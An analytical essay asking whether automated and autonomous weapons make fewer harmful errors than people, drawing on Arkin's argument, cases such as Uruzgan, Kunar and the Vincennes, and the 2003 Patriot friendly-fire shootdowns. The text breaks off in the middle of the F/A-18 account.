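# Do automated weapons make fewer harmful errors than people? The military evidence and the proof that should be required

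## The claim and the comparison it makes

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used one for decades, the Phalanx, a gun that finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. *Automated systems* are a broader category. They classify, recommend or engage by their own programmed or learned rules, whether or not a person approves the result. The category includes the Phalanx and also software that marks vehicles in drone video for an analyst. Militaries are now giving such systems work that soldiers used to do by eye, and people who favour the change often make the humanitarian argument that machines will kill fewer civilians, and fewer troops on their own side, than people do.

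### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the strongest form of the claim in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a 2013 essay supported partly by research funding from the US Army. He writes that soldiers break the laws of war for reasons military lawyers know well, such as a wish for revenge after heavy losses, inexperience, unclear orders, contempt for the enemy, and pressure to produce a high body count. He adds that modern combat puts soldiers in conditions "under which no human being was ever designed to function."

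A robot could lack several of these weaknesses. It has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it. Engineers can build it without fear or anger. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin links this habit to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine data from more sensors than a person can, and do it faster. If such a robot obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, fewer noncombatants would die, and Arkin concludes that "there may even exist a moral imperative for its use".

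Arkin acknowledges that every step of this argument is conditional. He thinks the goal is "ultimately attainable", but "not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations where the robot works alongside soldiers. He describes his laboratory's results, a prototype that his team had tested in simulation, as baby steps. He supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet international standards.

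The "if" in Arkin's claim is easy to drop. A shortened version of the essay, IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, does not mention the simulation. In its main text Arkin still writes "if a warfighting robot can eventually exceed human performance", but the highlighted quotation beside it leaves out the "if" and reads "A warfighting robot can eventually exceed human performance".

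### Governments and a manufacturer

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, lists five ways the technology could spare civilians: munitions that disarm themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, better forecasts of a strike's effects, automatic identification and engagement of targets, and less need to shoot back at once in self-defence. Most of the paper describes possible benefits, but one sentence states, without citing a study, that "smart" weapons with autonomous functions "have been shown to reduce risks of harm to civilians".

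The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. Hundreds of American sorties failed to destroy it over seven years, and then a handful of laser-guided bombs succeeded. This is good evidence that guided bombs work better than unguided ones, but people chose the target both times, so it doesn't show whether a machine would choose targets better. American policy also still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that the Pentagon's directive deliberately leaves flexible, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

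Russia states the claim as fact rather than as a possibility. Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy head of its UN delegation, told a General Assembly committee in October 2025 that it was "already clear" that weapons with AI can "demonstrate greater efficiency and accuracy than human operators", but he gave no figures (*Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025).

Companies make the claim too, sometimes for a narrower task. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms maker Anduril, addressed the worry that an AI weapon might confuse a fishing boat with a Chinese destroyer. He said that a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are unmistakable, and that he would bet his life on every detection. He also told the audience not to take his word for it, since he sells the weapons. He may well be right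 about destroyers, but he did not give the rate at which sailors with the same sensors make that mistake, and that rate could also be close to zero. Elsewhere Luckey has presented using such weapons as a duty, much as Arkin did, but without Arkin's condition. Thubron, in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, quotes him as seeing "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", where by saying "inferior" he assumes the result of the comparison.

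### The reply that no such system existed

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave the sceptics' first answer, which was that robots had no sensing or vision that could reliably tell combatants from civilians. Arkin was comparing people with a hoped-for machine, which had no error rate to measure.

This reply always needed one qualification, because autonomous weapons already existed. Arkin lists the Phalanx and the Patriot missile system, and Patriot batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. But nobody had demonstrated a weapon that could distinguish between people on the ground.

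The simplest version of the reply no longer fits events. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area that "we know everything will be dead". Unlike Arkin's robot, a weapon that kills everything in an area spares civilians only if the people who picked the area made sure it held none.

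The other case is worse for the claim. Moffett (2026) recounts in *Faster, not wiser* that on 6 July 2026 Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia with drones that no operator controlled. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them.

There are now real systems to examine, but the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, still judges that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI "remain untested". The incidents in Ukraine do not test them, because an error rate also depends on the number of attacks. Three civilian deaths in ten autonomous attacks would be a far worse record than three in ten thousand.

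### Which harm counts as an error

A *harmful error* here is a use of force that kills or injures someone, or destroys something, that the attacker would not have chosen to hit knowing the facts. According to Moffett, the three people in Zaporizhzhia were not the target, so their deaths count.

People make such errors with good equipment and good intentions. Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. This was *fratricide*, or friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. It was also a *misidentification*, an attack on a person or object mistaken for a military target.

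*Collateral damage* is harm to civilians or civilian objects near a target that the attacker identified correctly. It only partly overlaps with harmful error. For example, a bomb might hit an arms store and kill a family next door. If the planners thought the house was empty, the deaths are both collateral damage and a harmful error. If they knew the family was there, the deaths are still collateral damage, and may or may not be lawful, but no one made an error of fact.

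The definition also excludes the deliberate killing of civilians, which divides Arkin's argument into a part about crimes, which come from revenge and bloodlust, and a part about mistakes, which come from bad light, bad intelligence and scenario fulfilment. A robot without anger might commit no massacres of its own accord and still misidentify more people than a calm soldier would. It would also carry out a massacre if its owner configured it to do so.

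The same distinction limits a popular piece of evidence against the claim. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Mako counters Russia's promises by citing the record in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. He reports that Russian operators with live video and full control have deliberately hunted civilians. This weakens the idea that precision protects civilians no matter who operates the weapon. But it is poor evidence on whether machines err more than people, because people were steering the drones and many of the deaths were not errors.

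### The comparison written out

With those terms fixed, the claim fits on one line:

(harmful errors with the machine ÷ machine exposure) < (harmful errors by people ÷ human exposure), in the same task and the same conditions.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for error, such as sorties, engagements or strikes. The right-hand side is the *human baseline*, the rate at which people make harmful errors in the same task. If a machine makes 4 harmful errors in 200 engagements and people make 30 in 1,000, the rates are 2 and 3 percent, and the claim holds so far. The research organisation CNA (2018) urged the Geneva talks to judge autonomy by this sort of outcome, fewer "inadvertent engagements", and to spend less time on process questions such as human control. Following that advice requires both error counts, both exposures, similar conditions, complete counting and enough data.

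Exposure is easy to forget because uneventful flights don't make the news. Mako's 120 percent is a rise in the number of casualties. If the number of drone flights had tripled over the same year, casualties per flight would have fallen. The error rate also depends on the unit of exposure, and a machine that mostly watches will look very safe per sortie. Ten errors in 1,000 sorties is a rate of 1 percent, but if only 100 of those sorties ended in an attack, the rate per attack is 10 percent.

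More harmful errors may go uncounted on one side of the comparison than on the other. Suppose a foot patrol and a drone each cause ten harmful errors in the same number of engagements. The patrol walks up to the bodies and reports nine. Nobody visits the drone's targets, and investigators learn of only five, so the drone appears almost twice as safe.

It is harder to ensure that machines and people are compared under similar conditions. Ramos contrasts the sky, where sensors can easily tell objects apart because there is little clutter, with a ruined street, where a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or about to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but opposes them in close ground combat. If commanders reason as he does, they will use machines mostly where targets are easier to identify and leave the harder settings to people, so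 comparing the totals will be misleading. The invented figures below illustrate the size of this effect.

| Harmful errors per engagement | Open desert | City | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 in 100 (1%) | 36 in 400 (9%) | 37 in 500 (7.4%) |
| Machine | 8 in 400 (2%) | 12 in 100 (12%) | 20 in 500 (4%) |

The machine does worse than people in both the desert and the city, but its overall rate is little more than half the human one because it did most of its work in the desert. Terrain is a *confounder* here, meaning a factor other than automation that differs between the two sides and could explain a difference in harm. Confounders also arise over time. If an army installs targeting software in the same month as it tightens its rules for opening fire, it cannot attribute any fall in civilian deaths to the software alone.

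The claim also depends on which people the machine is compared with. Arkin's soldier is frightened and within range of the enemy, but a drone pilot at a console is out of danger, as a machine's operator would be, and has time to wait. The benefit of having no body at risk therefore comes from distance and doesn't require machine judgment. Better sensors don't require it either, since they can inform a person as well as a program. Ramos believes that software which combined his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, but he still wants a human to make the decision. A case for replacing human judgment therefore has to show that the machine alone makes fewer harmful errors than a person who has the machine's help, not just fewer than an exhausted platoon leader with a radio.

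That person can be a poor check. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, an analyst who would have asked for a second look at a blurred shape may approve it as a target because the software has already marked it "hostile". Someone therefore has to measure the errors that the person and machine make together separately from the errors either makes alone.

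The comparison needs enough data to rule out luck. A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. If a machine makes 2 harmful errors in 100 engagements, its observed rate is 2 percent, but the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. If the human rate is 3 percent, the machine's true rate could be far lower than that or more than twice as high.

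### Two ways to err

So far the comparison counts only attacks on people or things that should have been spared. A weapon can also make the error of not attacking a real target. The Brennan Center warns of both errors when it describes systems that misidentify civilians while "overlooking genuine threats". Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass along a road and 10 of them carry fighters. The *base rate*, the share of real targets among everything the system observes, is then 1 percent. A detector that correctly flags nine in ten of the fighters' vehicles and wrongly flags one in ten of the others will flag 9 real targets and 99 civilian vehicles. If 500 of the vehicles carried fighters, a base rate of 50 percent, the same detector would flag 450 real targets and 50 civilian vehicles.

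Now suppose that the operators, alarmed by those 99 wrong flags, require more certainty before the weapon fires. Wrong flags might drop to 10, while the number of fighters' vehicles that get through rises from 1 to 5. If the operators keep raising the requirement, the weapon will eventually never fire. It will then make no harmful errors and beat every human baseline, but it will be useless. Its failure to fire may also cause harm. If an air-defence battery doesn't fire, the missile gets through, and the count of the battery's harmful errors leaves out the people the missile kills.

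Arkin addresses this difficulty by requiring robots to obey the law better than soldiers do "without mission performance erosion", a parenthetical condition that official versions of his standard tend to omit. He also has a fair point about caution, since a robot that can risk driving closer for a second look gains information and may reduce both wrongful attacks and missed targets. But anyone who reports a low rate of wrongful attacks must also report how many real targets the same weapon, at the same setting, failed to attack.

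## How often people make harmful errors in war

The human error rate should be easier to find than the rate for automated weapons, because modern armies investigate many of their mistakes. The most useful figures come from Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2018 CNA paper after years of studying civilian casualties for the US military. He found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. That made it about as common a cause as collateral damage, which people often assume accounts for most civilian casualties.

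During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent. The share was higher in the 1991 Gulf War, at 24 percent, according to Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban*, which also reports that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost.

Lewis used his figures to argue that having a human pull the trigger does not guarantee a good outcome. The figures support that argument, but they are not a baseline for human error.

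### Why a share is not a rate

Friendly fire's share of losses doesn't measure how often American gunners fired when they had a friendly vehicle in their sights, because the share also depends on how many vehicles the enemy destroys. In 1991, friendly fire destroyed 27 vehicles and other causes destroyed 8, so friendly fire accounted for 77 percent of the losses. If the Iraqis had destroyed 100, the same 27 American mistakes would have accounted for only 21 percent.

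The Afghan figure has the same weakness. Suppose an army causes 100 civilian casualties, half through misidentification and half as collateral damage, and then halves the collateral damage. Misidentification's share rises from half to two thirds (50 of 75 casualties), although the soldiers are no worse at telling civilians from fighters. The figure also measures victims rather than errors, so one error that kills twenty people counts as much as twenty errors that kill one person each.

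To calculate how often soldiers make harmful errors, we would need to know how many times they decided whether to shoot at a possible enemy. Most of those decisions leave no record, especially correct decisions to hold fire. A Pentagon study, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, acknowledged that the military had begun to record incidents but that no person or office in the department was responsible for assessing the problem of civilian casualties as a whole. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the legal scholar Marta Bo (2025) asks whether anyone can meaningfully compare machine errors with human errors when statistics on human errors are lacking.

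Without a proper rate, people tend to overstate the share when they repeat it. Trabucco and Heller write that human misidentification caused nearly half of *all* civilian casualties in the Afghan war. Lewis's figure covers only the casualties that US forces caused, and insurgents caused most of the rest. For 2009, the United Nations attributed 596 civilian casualties to NATO and Afghan government forces and 1,630 civilian deaths to insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Even if mistaken identity had caused all 596, the share would have been well below half.

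### Kunar, 2011

Individual cases can't supply an error rate either, but they show where errors arise. On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain observation post in Kunar province saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. According to CNA, insurgents had attacked the post every day of the previous week and had once fired from close to that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander judged that an attack was imminent and approved fire in self-defence.

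An hour later the district police reported that the fire had killed one girl and wounded four, all between 6 and 17 years old. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals. The weapon was probably a sickle, and the girls weren't wearing their headscarves because they were using them to carry the grass. There were five casualties, so the soldiers had apparently failed to see one of the girls.

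Each inference was reasonable by itself, but they were linked by the expectation of an attack, which made the digging and the curved piece of metal seem hostile. That expectation also shaped the first official account. Pajhwok's *NATO examines civilian casualty claims in Kunar* (2011) reported that NATO's statement the next day described four armed individuals in camouflage. In a Reuters report reproduced by the Afghan women's organisation RAWA (2011), the provincial governor gave a third version, in which troops under attack returned fire and hit girls who were gathering firewood near an insurgent hideout. If nobody had come forward for the girls, the incident could have stayed on file as the killing of four fighters. Such misrecording is one reason counts of human error are too low.

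Trabucco and Heller describe an almost identical scene, in which women cut grass with sickles where the enemy has attacked before. They write that any combatant, human or machine, would have to recognise the clothes as civilian, see that there is no military emblem, tell grass-cutting from building a fighting position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. They suspect that machines will eventually do this better than soldiers, but write that the research needed to settle the question does not exist for either side.

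### Uruzgan, 2010

The error behind the attack in Uruzgan province fifteen months earlier developed more slowly and is better documented. Holder (2022) reconstructs it in *Compliance Trap* from the transcripts in the US Army's investigation. At 3 a.m. on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team and about thirty Afghan soldiers and police landed by helicopter near a village to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was empty, but radio intercepts indicated that insurgents were gathering to attack.

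A gunship crew then noticed vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. Lewis believes the mistake began here. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, he recalls that the Americans knew which direction the enemy fighters were in, looked along that line, and settled on the nearest group they found. The group was made up of more than thirty civilians, and the Americans went on to watch them for more than three hours.

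The crew of a Predator drone did most of the watching from an air base in Nevada, while image analysts in Florida studied the same video. The crew believed they could see three rifles, and the analysts agreed. When the analysts reported children, the crew disputed it, and after some negotiation the children were described as "adolescents". The controller who directed aircraft from the ground remarked, "Twelve to thirteen years old with a weapon is just as dangerous." The crew interpreted a scuffle beside one of the vehicles as a possible use of human shields. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took it as proof that they were Taliban. Even when the vehicles turned west, away from the village, the crew described the movement as flanking.

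The ground commander couldn't see any of this and depended on what the crew told him. According to CNA, his force never learned that the analysts had reported children, but Holder says the controller took part in the discussion in which they were relabelled as adolescents. At 8:46 a.m. two helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were by then 12 kilometres from the troops according to CNA and 21 kilometres from the village according to Holder. The pilots stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that women were present. Searchers found no weapons. The passengers were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban persecuted, and they had travelled together in the dark for safety. Village elders named 23 dead, while the American investigators identified 15 or 16.

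The helicopter crews hit what their commander had told them to hit, but the description that reached him was wrong. Several people had added to that description over the morning. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), a summary by U.S. Forces Afghanistan, faults the drone crew for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was harmless, and the command posts for failing to analyse the situation. The full report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, credits the commander with patience but finds that the time he gained "was wasted".

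The Predator crew were in no danger and had all morning, so taking people out of harm's way did not fix the problem, which is awkward for one part of Arkin's argument. But the way they interpreted the prayers and the turn west supports another part, because it is a clear case of what he calls scenario fulfilment.

### The Vincennes, 1988

Arkin's own example of scenario fulfilment is an even purer case, because the machine's data were correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar. The tapes showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily from take-off and transmitted a civilian identification code.

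The crew in the ship's control room came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left, and assigned it to the airliner. Others reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and an unconscious wish to fit the data to an expected attack may have played a major part in the mistake.

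A program that compared successive altitudes would not have mistaken this climb for a dive, so the Vincennes incident is good evidence for automating that comparison. It is weaker evidence for automating the decision to fire, because the displays made the altitude trend hard to see, and a clearer display would have corrected the crew's mistake and left the captain in charge.

### What soldiers said in a survey

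Arkin relies on a US Army survey for evidence of deliberate abuse, as distinct from error. In 2006 the Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team questioned more than 1,700 soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported that they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by unnecessarily hitting someone or damaging property. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 percent agreed that they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Fifty-five percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

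These disturbing answers support Arkin's view that anger and contempt are common in war, but they do not give an error rate. No question measured how often respondents had shot the wrong person, and the 10 percent is a share of people, not of encounters. Soldiers also may not act on their attitudes, and a soldier who respects civilians can still mistake a sickle for a rifle.

Attitudes may still contribute to errors by changing how much evidence a soldier wants before firing. In laboratory work that supports this possibility, the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues showed police officers brief pictures of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects. The officers recognised the objects equally well in both groups, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man and so wrongly "shot" Black men more often.

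### Heller, his critics and a Ranger

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller draws on dozens of experiments, including that one, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an imaginary person who sees accurately, reasons soundly and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and they take mental shortcuts. In one study, American cadets more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. Students who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In a group of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 percent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants.

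Heller finds the same habits in actual operations. On the Vincennes, crew members said more than once that the aircraft might be civilian, but the captain did not change his first judgment. In Kabul in 2021, American forces expected an attack from a particular make of car, and a drone strike on one killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Unlike the combat record, the experiments include a known number of decisions, so researchers can calculate a true error rate by dividing the wrong shots by the number of pictures shown. But the participants were looking at pictures, with no radio, no comrades to ask and nobody shooting at them. Soldiers in combat could do worse or better, depending on which of these differences matters most. The experiments are therefore good evidence that certain biases exist, but they don't reliably show how many harmful errors those biases cause in war.

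Heller's reply to Bo, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), concedes that no one can reproduce combat in a laboratory but points to plentiful data on how well soldiers shoot. His earlier article cites an Army study of 2,000 soldiers, a quarter of whom could not hit 23 of 40 targets in simulated combat. He is right that a stray bullet can kill a civilian. But poor aim is a different error from choosing the wrong target, as happened at Uruzgan, where the missiles struck the vehicles the crews had aimed at. A better gunsight could reduce poor aim without a machine selecting whom to shoot.

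Schwarz and Renic (2025), two of Heller's critics, deny in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that their case depends on soldiers being good or rational. They accuse him of idealising machines by comparing real people with an imagined one. This is partly fair, because his evidence on people is about the present, while much of his case for machines is a forecast. But he draws a sensible conclusion from the uncertainty: any state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that it complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would in the same situation. Under that rule, a lack of evidence about how well soldiers would comply counts against the state.

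Legal compliance is too coarse a measure, though. According to Holder, the Uruzgan investigation found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. CNA likewise treats Kunar as an honest mistake, not a crime. A machine could match the soldiers' legal record and still attack twice as many families, as long as each attack looked reasonable given the information available.

When Ramos authorised the fire that wounded two of his own Rangers, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight, had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and had already taken casualties. His judgment failed under the conditions in which Heller expects judgment to fail. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Yet he concludes that a person should still decide whether to fire, because close combat requires soldiers to infer intent. A child crouching by a road might be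 playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks a program that matches pixels to patterns cannot work out which.

Heller and Ramos disagree less than their titles suggest. Heller thinks machines may soon outperform people in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities this could take decades or never happen. Ramos accepts autonomous weapons in much the same places. They disagree about what the task on the ground involves. Heller thinks applying the law mostly depends on recognising visible things, such as a uniform or raised hands, and that machines are suited to this. Kunar fits his view fairly well, since the difference between a sickle and a rifle is visible. It also fits Ramos's view, because the soldiers fired on what they took to be *hostile intent*, the threat of an imminent attack, and cameras cannot record intentions. Heller replies that people are bad at judging intentions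 too. The Predator pilot who saw a prayer and inferred an ambush is a good example, though a machine would not necessarily have done better.

### The baseline moves

Heller also argues that armies will improve machines more easily than soldiers, because biases are hard to train out of people. The war in Afghanistan complicates this argument, although the US military did fail to improve for years. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes Lewis as saying that from 2006 to 2009 commanders investigated each bad incident, changed the guidance and promised that it would not happen again, but it did. In May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the American estimate.

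General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the international force soon afterwards, changed how units prepared. According to CNA, planners weighed the risks to civilians before an operation and looked for alternatives, such as placing snipers in advance so that troops in trouble would rely less on artillery or bombs. Surveillance crews learned what normal life in an area looked like, so that ordinary activity would seem less suspicious. After Uruzgan, the military also ordered tougher training scenarios and standard terminology, which made sense given the argument over the word "adolescent".

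These changes reduced the number of decisions that soldiers had to make under immediate pressure, but did not remove confirmation bias. CNA reports that civilian casualties caused by the international force fell over time, with no apparent harm to the mission and no rise in casualties among the troops. In some settings, missions became more effective.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives no before-and-after rates, many things changed at once, and a fall in casualties could partly reflect fewer or different engagements. Lewis also bases the finding on studies he took part in. Errors continued after McChrystal's changes, with the Uruzgan incident happening eight months later. In March 2011 NATO helicopters killed nine boys gathering firewood, whom the crews had mistaken for the attackers of a base, as Rubin and Rahimi (2011) reported in the *New York Times*. The Kunar incident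 followed in May. Still, human performance fairly clearly improved, so a machine judged against it would have faced a different standard in 2012 than in 2008.

### Which human should the machine beat?

Whether an automated weapon makes fewer harmful errors than people can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1,000 engagements average units make 6 harmful errors, well-trained units make 4, and units using the best current procedures make 2. A weapon that makes 3 would make half as many errors as average units, but 50% more than units using the best procedures. Its maker and its critics could therefore draw opposite conclusions from accurate figures.

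Average human performance is the right comparison for some decisions. A commander who has poorly trained troops, a working machine and no time to retrain anyone needs to know which will do less harm tomorrow. But the claim that machines should replace human judgment concerns what an army should build and buy over many years, when it could also buy better planning, more surveillance and better training. If those would save more civilians than the machine, then outperforming the average human does not justify replacing human judgment. Trabucco and Heller's research plan allows for this possibility by including a step to find out whether human performance can improve.

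The soldiers in the comparison should also get the same planning and surveillance as the machine. Otherwise, the benefits of the planners' work will be counted as benefits of the software.

One could reasonably object that the best procedures exist mainly on paper. American forces in Iraq changed their tactics in 2005 to reduce shootings of civilians at checkpoints and near convoys, but CNA notes that these lessons did not carry over to Afghanistan, where troops faced the same difficulties. An army can copy software to every unit much faster than it can spread new habits. Automated weapons should therefore be compared with how units perform in the field under the best procedures, including their failures. Those failures would include Uruzgan, where the team was already operating under McChrystal's directive.

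## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented harmful errors by an automated weapon are those of the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three men in them. Britain and the United States both investigated. The batteries fired so rarely that the Army could count every engagement, which makes it possible to calculate an error rate. Most records of human error lack the total needed to do this.

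### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers run the engagement. The system keeps a *track* for each object the radar follows, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and direction. Software compares the track with stored descriptions of threats and shows the crew a matching symbol. It may class the object as an aircraft, a *tactical ballistic missile* or an *anti-radiation missile*. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range rocket that climbs and then falls on its target at great speed. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions, so it threatens the battery itself.

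The battery also sends the object a coded radio signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. This system is called *identification friend or foe*, or IFF. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. Neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can reply, so silence is ambiguous. But the Patriot software treated silence as one of the signs of a hostile missile, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

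A crew with enough time can investigate a track further. The news agency UPI (2003) reported that an operator can call up the track's flight history, check whether the object is following a route reserved for friendly aircraft, and use data from neighbouring units.

John Hawley has more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, much of it as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it will fire unless an operator stops it. The operator can block launches against a particular target, order a ceasefire, or destroy an interceptor already in the air. In automatic mode Patriot is therefore an autonomous weapon with a human veto. Hawley complains that this mode is mostly "all-or-none" and gives the crew few other ways to influence an engagement.

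A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier air, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance told units not to use automatic mode. Units later used it against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that crews engaged these missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" in both the 1991 and 2003 wars.

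### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in London), two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew fired, and the interceptor hit the second Tornado, killing both airmen instantly.

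The British board listed eight contributory factors. One was the software's description of an anti-radiation missile. It covered the many types in use around the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought the description should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Another factor was a fault in the Tornado's transponder, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any challenge during the mission. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the Patriot battery, and the board thought this had further raised the risk.

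The battery could also reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, the other Tornado had a working transponder, and the crew would have been more likely to override the classification if they had known the two jets were flying as a pair.

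Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The board said about one minute, and FlightGlobal reported that the newly trained operators had less than that while monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at under ten seconds. The difference matters because a crew might check the flight history in a minute but can do little in ten seconds except accept or refuse what is on the screen. The board believed that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the software would have reclassified it.

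US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That is fair to the crew, but the faulty transponder explains only why the Tornado was not identified as friendly. The system classified it as a missile because of its broad criteria. McCarthy separates the failures in the same way in an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), and notes that the battery relied on Mode 4 alone for identification.

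### The F-16

A few days into the war, another Patriot battery's fire-control radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one, fired at it and disabled it. UPI repeated a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from incoming artillery and left the system in automatic mode.

The incident does not appear among the Patriot's engagements because the Patriot launched nothing, although it could easily have shot down the pilot's aircraft, as it did the Tornado. The pilot made the harmful error under the threat of a radar lock that may have come from an unattended machine.

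### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. UPI reported that a British commander assured his aircrews that "there is no danger of inadvertent engagement".

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to their carrier, past a Patriot battalion near Karbala in central Iraq. According to CNA, the crew of an E-3 radar surveillance plane was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. The Patriot units were tracking them as unknown, and nobody matched the two sets of tracks. Then a ballistic missile track appeared, heading for the area the battalion was defending.

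Two batteries and the battalion's command centre all mistook the track for an Iraqi missile. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The batteries used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake, so the agreement between the reports was weaker evidence than it seemed.

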